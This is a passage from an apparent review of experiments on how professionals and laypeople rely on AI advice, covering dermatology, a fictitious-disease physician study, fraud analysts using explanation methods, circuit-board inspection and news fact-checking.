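Physicians also responded to the model's accuracy. On the 236 images where both versions made the same predictions, dermatologists changed their lists in 40% of cases with the 47%-accurate model and in 47% of cases with the 84%-accurate model. For primary care physicians, the figures were 54% and 61%. The lower rates among dermatologists don't necessarily mean that they trusted the model less, because they had more often listed the right disease already.

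Dermatologists' expertise did not protect them from the effects of a small change in the interface. Half of the physicians saw the button for putting the suggestion first at the top of the choices, and half saw it at the bottom. Moving it to the bottom reduced the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 7 points among primary care physicians and by 12 points among dermatologists, for whom the effect was about as large as that of having the 47% model.

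The effect on patients with dark skin did depend on expertise. Both groups were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin when working alone. The 47% model widened this gap by 5 percentage points among primary care physicians (p = 0.008) but did not significantly change it among dermatologists, even though the model was about equally accurate on both skin tones. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. Primary care physicians need more help with skin disease than dermatologists do, but a developer who tested this model only on dermatologists would have missed the harm to primary care patients.

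## Physicians asked about a fictitious disease

The physicians in the X-ray and skin experiments could draw on their training. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) instead asked 223 physicians to treat a fictitious disease with a fictitious drug. An AI had wrongly sorted the patients into two types, and most of the physicians followed its classification.

This was a masked task given to experts, so the participants could not use most of their expertise.

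### Sixty patients and a wrong label

The team ran two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second after exclusions. All of them came from Prolific and said they worked as doctors. They averaged 13.1 years of experience in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second, and general medicine was the most common specialty.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They read that some patients were more likely than others to improve with the drug, and that an AI had classified each patient's sensitivity to it as high or low. They learned nothing about how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it.

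Each physician then saw 60 patients in random order, 30 of each type. The screen showed the name of the disease and the AI's label, but no history, symptoms or test results. The physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated how effective the drug was for each type, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

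In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between these rates, so the correct rating was 50 for both types of patient. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. Physicians could discover that the labels were wrong by comparing the two types of patient, and that the second drug had no effect by comparing treated with untreated patients.

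| | Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Treated patients who recovered, out of all 30 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Recovery rate, treated and untreated together | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
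| Right rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows are expected values, calculated from the treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates.

In both experiments, physicians treated far more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated the drug about 20 points more effective for them (p < 0.001 for each difference). This harmed patients when the drug was effective, because the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and five fewer of them recovered than in the highly sensitive group.

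The wrong label therefore produced outcomes that seemed to confirm it. A physician who noticed only the recovery rate for each type would have seen 65% against 48% and concluded that the AI was right. In the second experiment, both types recovered equally often, but a related mistake can explain the result instead. Physicians saw about twice as many treated patients recover among those labelled highly sensitive because they had treated twice as many. Someone who remembers these cases and neglects the others will think that the drug works better for that type.

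Ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 with both drugs, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Physicians may have based their ratings on this recovery rate without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. But the rate was the same for both types of patient, so the lower ratings for the "lowly sensitive" patients need another explanation, such as the label itself or the number of patients treated.

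### How much the outcomes could teach

Vinas and colleagues argue that physicians had the information they needed to see that the classification was wrong. But each physician had little evidence. In the first experiment, each treated about 27 patients of one type and 17 of the other, so the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' recovery rates was about 28 percentage points. A physician who initially believed that the AI had found a real difference of 20 points could not rule it out from her own patients' results, and she had no reason to think that the AI's developers had seen as few patients as she had.

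The evidence against the useless drug was stronger. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, so the margin of error on the drug's effect was about 23 points, small enough to rule out an effectiveness of 47, and certainly of 68. Limited evidence can therefore excuse much of the physicians' belief in the labels, but not their belief in the drug, unless they took "effectiveness" to mean the recovery rate of treated patients.

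Studies have repeatedly found that laypeople can come to believe a useless drug works. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* (Blanco, Barberia and Matute, 2014), people who used a fictitious medicine more often were more likely to believe in it, although it did nothing. Similarly, the physicians who gave the useless drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients rated it as more effective for them (r = 0.57), though the correlation could also arise because physicians who believed in the drug used it more. People make this error without any AI, so the result is weak evidence about how physicians use classifiers.

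### The same task with laypeople

Physicians and laypeople took part in separate studies. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), Vinas, Blanco and Matute gave nearly the same task to 99 Prolific users, with an effective drug, and to 170 psychology students, with a useless one. The recovery rates were the same as in the later experiments with physicians.

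In the lay study, the labels also came from a patient classification system that the team did not describe as an AI. Participants had a budget for the drug, which was tight for about half of them and abundant for the rest, although both budgets were large enough to treat all 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues describe no budget in the physicians' task, so the laypeople with abundant budgets are the closest comparison.

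The next table shows how strongly the labels influenced each group. Each figure is the average gap between the two types of patient, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The lay figures are calculated from the team's reported test statistics.

| | Effective drug: treatment | Effective drug: rating | Useless drug: treatment | Useless drug: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, abundant budget | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
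| Laypeople, tight budget | 1.87 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Physicians | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The labels affected physicians and laypeople in the same direction. When the drug was effective, they changed the ratings of physicians and of laypeople with abundant budgets by almost the same amount. These similarities support the team's conclusion that physicians, like other people, rely on a wrong classification.

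But when the drug worked, the label had more influence on whom the physicians treated. They clearly favoured the "highly sensitive" patients, whereas laypeople with abundant budgets gave the drug to both types at similar rates (the difference was not significant, p = 0.155).

The instructions may explain this gap. The laypeople's goal was to heal as many patients as possible, and those with abundant budgets also read that there was usually money left over, so they had little reason to withhold the drug. Physicians may also have been reluctant to give an unproven drug to somebody unlikely to benefit, which is sensible when drugs have side effects. If so, some of their training influenced their decisions even in a task designed to exclude it. The mention of AI could have contributed too. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the gap can't be attributed to medical training.

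### Bias or missing knowledge

Vinas and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. The first is that physicians have the same cognitive bias as laypeople, and medical training doesn't protect them from an AI's wrong classification. The second is that physicians deferred to the AI because they had no other information. Lyndsay syndrome is fictitious, so they couldn't use medical knowledge to judge whether the labels made sense, as they could with a real disease.

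On the second reading, these physicians were effectively laypeople in this experiment. Because the disease was fictitious, the knowledge that distinguishes a physician from a crowdworker was mostly useless. Their remaining advantage was whatever general skill in weighing evidence a medical education provides. A survey of the literature would still count them as domain experts, and they were real users in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms.

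One result counts against the idea that physicians deliberately chose to defer. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability after seeing all the patients, giving it a mean of 3.65 out of 5. If deference had depended on trust, physicians who rated the AI as less reliable should have treated the two types more alike, but the team found no such relationship. General attitudes towards AI made no significant difference either. However, a single question asked at the end is a crude measure of what physicians believed while making decisions.

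The first reading is also too broad if it covers all training. Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to work within established protocols, and suggest that those with experience in clinical research might be more willing to test a classification. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) reports that teaching people about scientific method makes them somewhat less prone to see effects where there are none. Even without knowing anything about the disease, a physician with research training could notice, for instance, that she had left too few "highly sensitive" patients untreated to judge the drug.

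### Clinicians with real diseases

If missing knowledge were the whole explanation, clinicians who could use their knowledge should resist wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. According to MDedge, each case included symptoms, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

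The clinicians were right in 73.0% of these judgements without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation that marked areas of the X-ray. Predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to 61.7%. If the cases shown with these biased predictions were as hard as those judged without AI, clinicians gave wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions that they would have got right alone.

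With explanations, the loss was still 9.1 points, even when they showed that the model was using irrelevant information. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), one biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat on the image. Clinicians know that body fat is not itself a sign of heart failure. But Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that a clinician must also understand what an explanation means, and someone who doesn't realise that the model based its diagnosis on the highlighted area can't use their medical knowledge to reject it.

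A smaller trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), used text from a language model instead of a classifier's label. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

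The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the partly flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the flawed group's accuracy on the three flawed cases was about 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those right answers may have come from physicians who never read the flawed advice.

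Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower score to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output uncritically. But every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial did not measure unaided accuracy. If good advice raised the other physicians' scores, those given flawed advice would have scored lower even if they ignored it. Jabbour and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, so their study is better evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy among clinicians who know the diseases in question.

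Both studies are evidence against the view that physicians would have resisted the AI if Lyndsay syndrome had been real. Medical knowledge probably still gives physicians some protection, since Qazi's physicians seem to have found the right diagnosis in more than half of the flawed cases, which people without medical training could hardly have done. Neither study included such people, so how much protection it gives is unknown. The studies also didn't test whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI, which was the main question in the experiments with the invented disease.

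### Familiar and invented diseases compared

The same expert may be more easily misled by wrong AI predictions about some diseases than about others. In another clinical study, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers suspected that wrong predictions misled participants who had first answered correctly but were unfamiliar with the diseases, though they had too few participants to confirm this.

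A direct test would ask the same physicians about both a familiar disease and an invented one, in random order. The patient sequence, labels and recovery rates would be the same for both. The drug would have to be new to the physicians in each case, because those who already know what a drug does have little to learn from the outcomes.

The wrong labels would also have to conflict with something physicians know. For example, the AI could openly sort patients by whether they are left-handed. A physician knows that handedness shouldn't affect how a urinary infection responds to an antibiotic, but it might matter in an invented disease of the brain. If medical training gives no protection, the gap of about 20 points between a physician's two effectiveness ratings should be as large for the infection as for the invented disease. If a lack of knowledge explains the earlier results, the gap should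 shrink or disappear for the infection.

Laypeople should do both tasks as well. If their gap shrank as much as the physicians', common sense or the realism of the task would explain this better than medical knowledge. Some participants should also receive correct labels, which Vinas and colleagues have not yet tested. When every label is worthless, a physician who ignores all AI advice, good or bad, looks like an ideal user.

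Such an experiment would be feasible. In the existing data, the gap between a physician's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 28 points. Detecting a 10-point reduction with 80% power would require about 60 to 125 physicians, depending on how consistent each physician is across the two diseases. Vinas and colleagues have already recruited more than 100 physicians twice.

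## Fraud analysts in a simplified and in a realistic test

Fraud analysts who review real purchases can use what they know, unlike the physicians who treated Lyndsay syndrome. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of a classifier's score helped three professional analysts. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with the same three people after making the task more like their normal work. Because the participants were the same, the two experiments show how much a study's design can alter its result.

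### Reviewing doubtful purchases

Both teams used purchases from a large online retailer and the fraud classifier the retailer was using. The classifier, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees to give each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 and declines those that score above 617, which together make up about 85% of the total. Analysts review the purchases in between, where the classifier is least certain, and a few others that the retailer's rules flag.

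An analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

In both experiments, analysts worked first with this information alone, then with the score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score, with red for those that raised it and green for those that lowered it. The researchers compared three ways of calculating the contributions:

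- LIME is the method from the income task with a real model.
- SHAP divides the score among the features according to how much each adds in combination with the others.
- TreeInterpreter follows the case through the decision trees and credits each feature with the changes that occur where a tree uses it.

These methods often explained the same score with different features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%.

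A score of 560 doesn't indicate whether the analyst should approve or decline. Without a predicted label, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate or a catch rate, so the experiments measure only whether the final decisions were right.

### What the revision changed

| | 2021 experiment | Revision | How the 2021 choice could have favoured explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, as at work | Analysts who expect little fraud may do badly with the score alone, leaving more for explanations to improve |
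| Options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate | An explanation could settle doubtful cases that analysts would normally escalate |
| Measure of success | Accuracy, error rates and time | Money lost and time | Accuracy rewards fewer false alarms even if costly frauds get through |
| Comparison conditions | Purchase data alone, score alone | The same, plus random and irrelevant explanations | A benefit from looking at the screen more carefully would count as a benefit of the explanation |
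| Questions after each case | Only with explanations | In every condition | The questions could prompt analysts to study the explanations, and the ratings had no baseline |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Small samples produce large chance differences, in either direction |

The random explanations listed features picked at random from those the classifier used. The irrelevant explanations listed facts such as the last two digits of an internet address.

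### Results of the two experiments

The last column of this table shows what accuracy would be in a sample with 15% fraud if analysts still declined the same shares of fraudulent and legitimate purchases.

| 2021 experiment | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per decision | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77% |
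| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72% |
| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78% |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79% |

The score made analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 points less accurate (p = 0.08, which the team counted as significant). With explanations, they regained part of that accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The average gain across the three methods was about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

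| Revision | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate purchases declined | Money lost | Seconds per decision | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| With score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| With score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
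| With score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| With score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| With score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce the money lost. Analysts took about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter and 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone. Random features did about as well as genuine explanations.

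Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one. The results do differ for the score, which lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment and raised it in theirs. But neither experiment found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The two estimates of that improvement were 7 points and about zero, and a rough test of the difference between them gives p ≈ 0.09.

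### Accuracy, money and time

Approving every purchase in the revised experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but it would have let through every fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, which is the money lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right.

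The calculation depends on estimates drawn from sales data and from conversations with the analysts. A legitimate purchase is worth four times its price, because the customer is likely to return. Wrongly declining it costs 0.8 times its price, since many customers pay another way and few leave for good. A missed fraud costs three times the price, which covers the lost goods, fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these values,

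regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of legitimate purchases declined) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases).

Suppose that 100 purchases cost $100 each and 15 of them are fraudulent. An analyst who approves them all is right 85 times and loses $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. A second analyst declines ten of the fraudulent purchases and 12 legitimate ones. She is right only 83 times but loses $2,460, a regret of 7.2%.

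Similarly, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret in the revision. Analysts using it declined few legitimate purchases, which helped accuracy, but they missed more fraud than with the score alone. If all purchases had cost the same, the regret with LIME would have been about 9.7%, so the mistakes in that condition seem to have involved more expensive purchases. None of the differences in regret was statistically significant. In the longer preprint, Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the cost estimates and found no combination that made any difference in regret significant.

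The score alone ranked third in accuracy but had the lowest regret and the fastest decisions. The researchers treated every escalated purchase as correctly decided and added ten minutes for the senior analyst's work. If the reported averages include those ten minutes, as the description of the method implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, and the analysts' own decisions became only about 6 seconds faster.

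### Which changes mattered

The share of fraud explains part of the reversal in the effect of the score. With 15% fraud, the accuracy lost in 2021 would fall from 11 points to 5, but the average advantage of explanations over the score alone would stay at about 7 points. Explanations also keep their advantage when the results are measured in money. If all purchases cost the same and 15% were fraudulent, the 2021 error rates would give a regret of 13.8% with the score alone and between 11.5% and 12.4% with explanations.

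The analysts' behaviour must therefore have changed, especially with the score alone. In that condition, they declined 25% of frauds and 20% of legitimate purchases in 2021, which is little better than choosing at random. In the revision, they declined 49% of frauds and 12% of legitimate purchases. Explanations looked useful in 2021 largely because the analysts did so poorly with the score alone.

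Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud performed worse when half the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts also had more practice by the second experiment, and chance may have contributed to their improvement. Escalation probably explains little of it, because the analysts escalated only 2.2% of purchases when they had the score.

Realistic cases also make the results less precise because they include fewer frauds. At 15% fraud, each condition in the revision had about 75 frauds, compared with 100 or 150 in the smaller 2021 samples. Analysts declined about 39% of frauds with the three genuine explanations and 49% with the score alone. The margin of error on this difference is about 13 points, so the revised experiment can't rule out that explanations made analysts miss substantially more fraud.

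### Confidence without better decisions

In the revision, analysts were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with genuine explanations. With genuine explanations, they also rated the available information more highly. They recognised that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor and rated the information lower, but did not escalate more purchases. Their expertise helped them judge the explanations but did not measurably improve their decisions.

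Laypeople reacted similarly in a different task. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment on matching documents, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but these participants made worse decisions. Highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents, did improve decisions.

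Ratings can also fail to reflect a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that people scored higher with explanations they could act on, although the difference from having no explanation was not significant in at least one comparison. Their ratings did not differ between these explanations, empty ones and none.

### Predicting the model's answer or making the decision

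The fraud experiments changed several things at once. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept the cases and explanations nearly the same and changed the participants' task. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of meals. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal.

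In one experiment, 183 people learned a meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's answer. Explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
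| Predicting the AI: participants who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Making the decision: acceptance rate | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision: catch rate | 63% | 48% |
| Making the decision: participants who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

A team that tested only predictions would have found no difference in performance and concluded that people prefer to be shown similar meals. When people made the decision themselves, they preferred the list of ingredients, although it led them to miss more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

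They attribute the reversal to attention. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. In a third study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the prediction task had. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. However, most of them were graduate students, and participants received $2 for about seven minutes in one online experiment and $5 for about ten in the other, so attention may not explain everything.

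People were right only 46% of the time without AI advice, but they could still catch many of the AI's errors when they saw pictures of similar meals, because they could recognise food. From one set of pictures, they could see that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with sauce. Laypeople could not use a similar display of a purchase's risk factors to catch errors unless they knew what fraud looks like.

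How much explanations can help also depends on the decision being studied. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and found that most explanations added almost nothing to what people could get from the text. Explanations could add more in the experiment on fake hotel reviews.

### Long series of cases

Experiments often give participants dozens of cases in a row, which may make them less careful. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to identify the professions described in 50 short biographies and showed them a classifier's prediction for each. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Every group of five cases contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

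Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each successive group of five cases, and people spent less time on later cases. Short sessions did not clearly help. Comparing participants' averages showed no significant difference between the two formats, but a regression on the time trends showed more overreliance in the short sessions. With about 12 people in each condition, both results are uncertain. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may not have been less tiring. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether long experiments cause overreliance or people come to trust any AI they use repeatedly.

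A long series of purchases is the realistic format for fraud analysts. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was less stressful than normal work because it involved far fewer purchases. But all three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so changes over time could look like effects of the display. In the revision, approvals rose from 72% of purchases at the start to about 86% in the last two conditions, which used random and irrelevant features. The share of frauds that the analysts declined fell, but this may reflect growing leniency rather than harm from explanations.

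In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour. They recommend introducing and removing the tool at different times for different people and comparing them with people who always or never have it, which requires many more than three participants.

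### Three analysts and one company

The revised experiment is closer to real work than most, but its results depend heavily on three analysts. In the interviews, one said explanations could point to data worth checking if they fitted past experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read and checked them carefully. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts, but this can't show how other analysts would behave. They note that no others were available in this setting.

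The analysts also said they were playing the part of a client's fraud analyst. At work, they would receive feedback on their mistakes and instructions from managers about what to prioritise. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading.

Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, employed six of the 2021 paper's seven authors and four of the revision's nine. The company had an interest in showing that a risk score helps, though accuracy was lower with the score in the first experiment. The negative result for explanations also has some support beyond the three analysts. According to Chen and Talwalkar, machine-learning models trained to detect fraud from the purchase data, the score and the explanation did not benefit from the explanation either. The explanations may therefore have contained little information useful to any reader for this task.

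*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an alternative to lists of six features, in which an AI agent uses a fixed set of tools to investigate a transaction after a classifier has scored it. According to the paper, evidence is limited on whether such an agent improves decisions beyond what the classifier achieves. Testing this would again require a condition with the score alone.

Simplified tasks can also leave out the tools professionals use to check an AI's output. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who looked for connections between crimes often checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods, such as a table comparing offenders' behaviour. They could not do this in an experiment that showed only the prediction and its explanation.

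## Factory inspection and fact-checking by professionals and crowdworkers

Giving professionals and crowdworkers nearly the same task is a more direct test of whether lay results carry over to professionals than giving the same analysts different versions of a task, as the two fraud experiments did. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with circuit boards in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, and another team ran one with news articles. The lay results predicted the professionals' results well for the circuit boards but less well for the articles.

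### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The factory experiment took place at a Siemens plant in Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers from a single shift, who knew the products and averaged 13.8 years of work experience. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject the boards in 200 photographs, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrongly fitted part.

The workers saw a picture of a faultless board of the same type beside each photograph, as they do in normal inspections. They also saw the model's quality score, from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Twenty-six workers, chosen at random, were also shown a heat map marking where the board differed from images of faultless ones. The model classified 195 of the 200 boards correctly, missing two defects and raising three false alarms.

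Senoner and colleagues then repeated the task with crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a third experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The researchers' model classified 45 of the X-rays correctly.

Each cell in the table gives the figure for participants who saw only the score, followed by the figure for those who also saw the heat map. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards (or healthy X-rays) that participants passed and the share of defects (or lesions) that they found. The last two rows are calculated from the other results.

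| | Factory workers | Crowdworkers, same boards | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 / 26 | 151 / 137 | 61 / 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% / 96.3% | 81.4% / 87.6% | 79.1% / 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% / 93.0% | 66.4% / 77.7% | 90.4% / 90.4% |
| Acceptance rate | 93.5% / 98.6% | 92.9% / 95.2% | 72.4% / 82.1% |
| Catch rate | 86.4% / 96.9% | 65.8% / 79.1% | 57.7% / 50.8% |
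| False alarms | 4.8% / 0.4% | 3.6% / 2.5% | 32% / 23% |
| Final accuracy | 93.3% / 98.6% | 92.2% / 94.8% | 71% / 79% |

### How closely the crowdworkers matched the factory workers

The heat map helped both factory workers and crowdworkers accept more of the model's correct predictions and catch more of its errors, without slowing them down. Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 6.3 points among crowdworkers (2.8 to 9.7). The share of defects found rose by 11.0 points among factory workers and 11.3 points among crowdworkers.

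The two gains in balanced accuracy differ by 1.4 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points. The heat map could therefore improve professionals' accuracy somewhat less than crowdworkers', or considerably more.

Balanced accuracy also gives the 28 defective boards as much weight as the 172 good ones. In plain accuracy, the heat map added about 5.2 points for factory workers and 2.6 for crowdworkers. The difference comes from false alarms, which the heat map almost eliminated among factory workers but reduced only slightly among crowdworkers. Factory workers may have known which visible differences are harmless, such as the dust and changes in lighting that Senoner and colleagues mention as causes of wrong predictions. Pay may also explain the difference, since crowdworkers could earn a bonus for finding defects, whereas factory workers received only their normal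 salary.

The crowdworkers' results were a poor guide to the professionals' performance. Crowdworkers with the heat map had slightly lower balanced accuracy than factory workers without it. Factory workers with the heat map averaged above the 97.5% accuracy that following every model prediction would have given, while crowdworkers averaged below it. A company that tested only crowdworkers would rightly have chosen the heat map, but might have wrongly concluded that the model should inspect the boards alone.

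The crowdworkers in the analysis were also a select group. Of the 861 who started, 431 dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or met another criterion for exclusion. Of these, 152 failed the tutorial, which every factory worker passed. The results therefore apply to crowdworkers who could follow the instructions. An effect of 6.3 points remains when the analysis includes those who finished late, approved every board or scored very badly.

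The catch rates come from only five photographs of boards, the ones on which the model made errors. Factory workers improved from 86.4% (95 of 110 decisions) to 96.9% (126 of 130). The comparison with crowdworkers is fair because they saw the same photographs. But nobody knows whether the two groups would respond as similarly to other errors, and recruiting more participants would not answer that.

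### A picture of the right answer

Senoner and colleagues chose the boards for the crowdworkers because a faultless product always looks the same, so someone with no knowledge of electronics can compare a board with a reference image. They did not give crowdworkers the X-rays, because healthy lungs vary too much between patients for such a comparison.

This result is consistent with the theorem about people without intuitions, because that theorem covers only explanations made from the model alone. The picture of a faultless board adds information about the right answer that does not come from the model, so even the alien in that argument could see that a part is missing.

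A further 142 crowdworkers, who had the reference image but no AI, found only 53.6% of the defects. Finding a small difference on a crowded board in ten seconds is hard. The heat map shows crowdworkers where to look, and they can then check that spot against the reference image, whether or not the model is right about it.

The radiologists could not do this. Their heat map marked the areas that most influenced the model, and they had to decide from their own knowledge whether a marked shadow was a lesion. With the heat map, they accepted more of the model's correct predictions, which reduced their false alarms. But they caught 50.8% of the model's errors with it, compared with 57.7% without it. The drop could be due to chance, since the margin of error is at least 8 points and the model again made only five errors. Still, the radiologists showed no sign of the improvement that both groups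 showed on the boards.

The effect on the catch rate among factory workers was closer to the effect among crowdworkers than to the effect among radiologists. The task seems to have mattered more than whether the participants were professionals. The reference image is one possible reason the X-ray results differed, but that experiment also used a different model and a different method of producing heat maps.

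### Journalists and crowdworkers checking news articles

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge how truthful eight news articles were. Participants rated each article unaided, then saw a simulated AI's rating and rated the article again. Two of the AI's eight ratings were wrong. The researchers chose clearly true or clearly false articles for these two ratings, so the errors were probably easier to notice than many real ones.

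Each participant used one of three displays. The first showed only the article, its source, its date and the AI's rating. The second added a readability score and coloured highlights marking emotional language and claims relevant to the article's truthfulness. The third instead added a short written explanation. People produced all the explanations, and the written ones drew on material such as summaries from fact-checking websites. The researchers describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might write.

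Crowdworkers were 73% accurate alone and 82% accurate with the AI, which was 75% accurate on its own. They achieved complementarity, meaning that crowdworkers and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone. Journalists were 88% accurate alone and 89% accurate with the AI, an insignificant change. A team that tested only crowdworkers would have greatly overestimated the tool's value to a newsroom.

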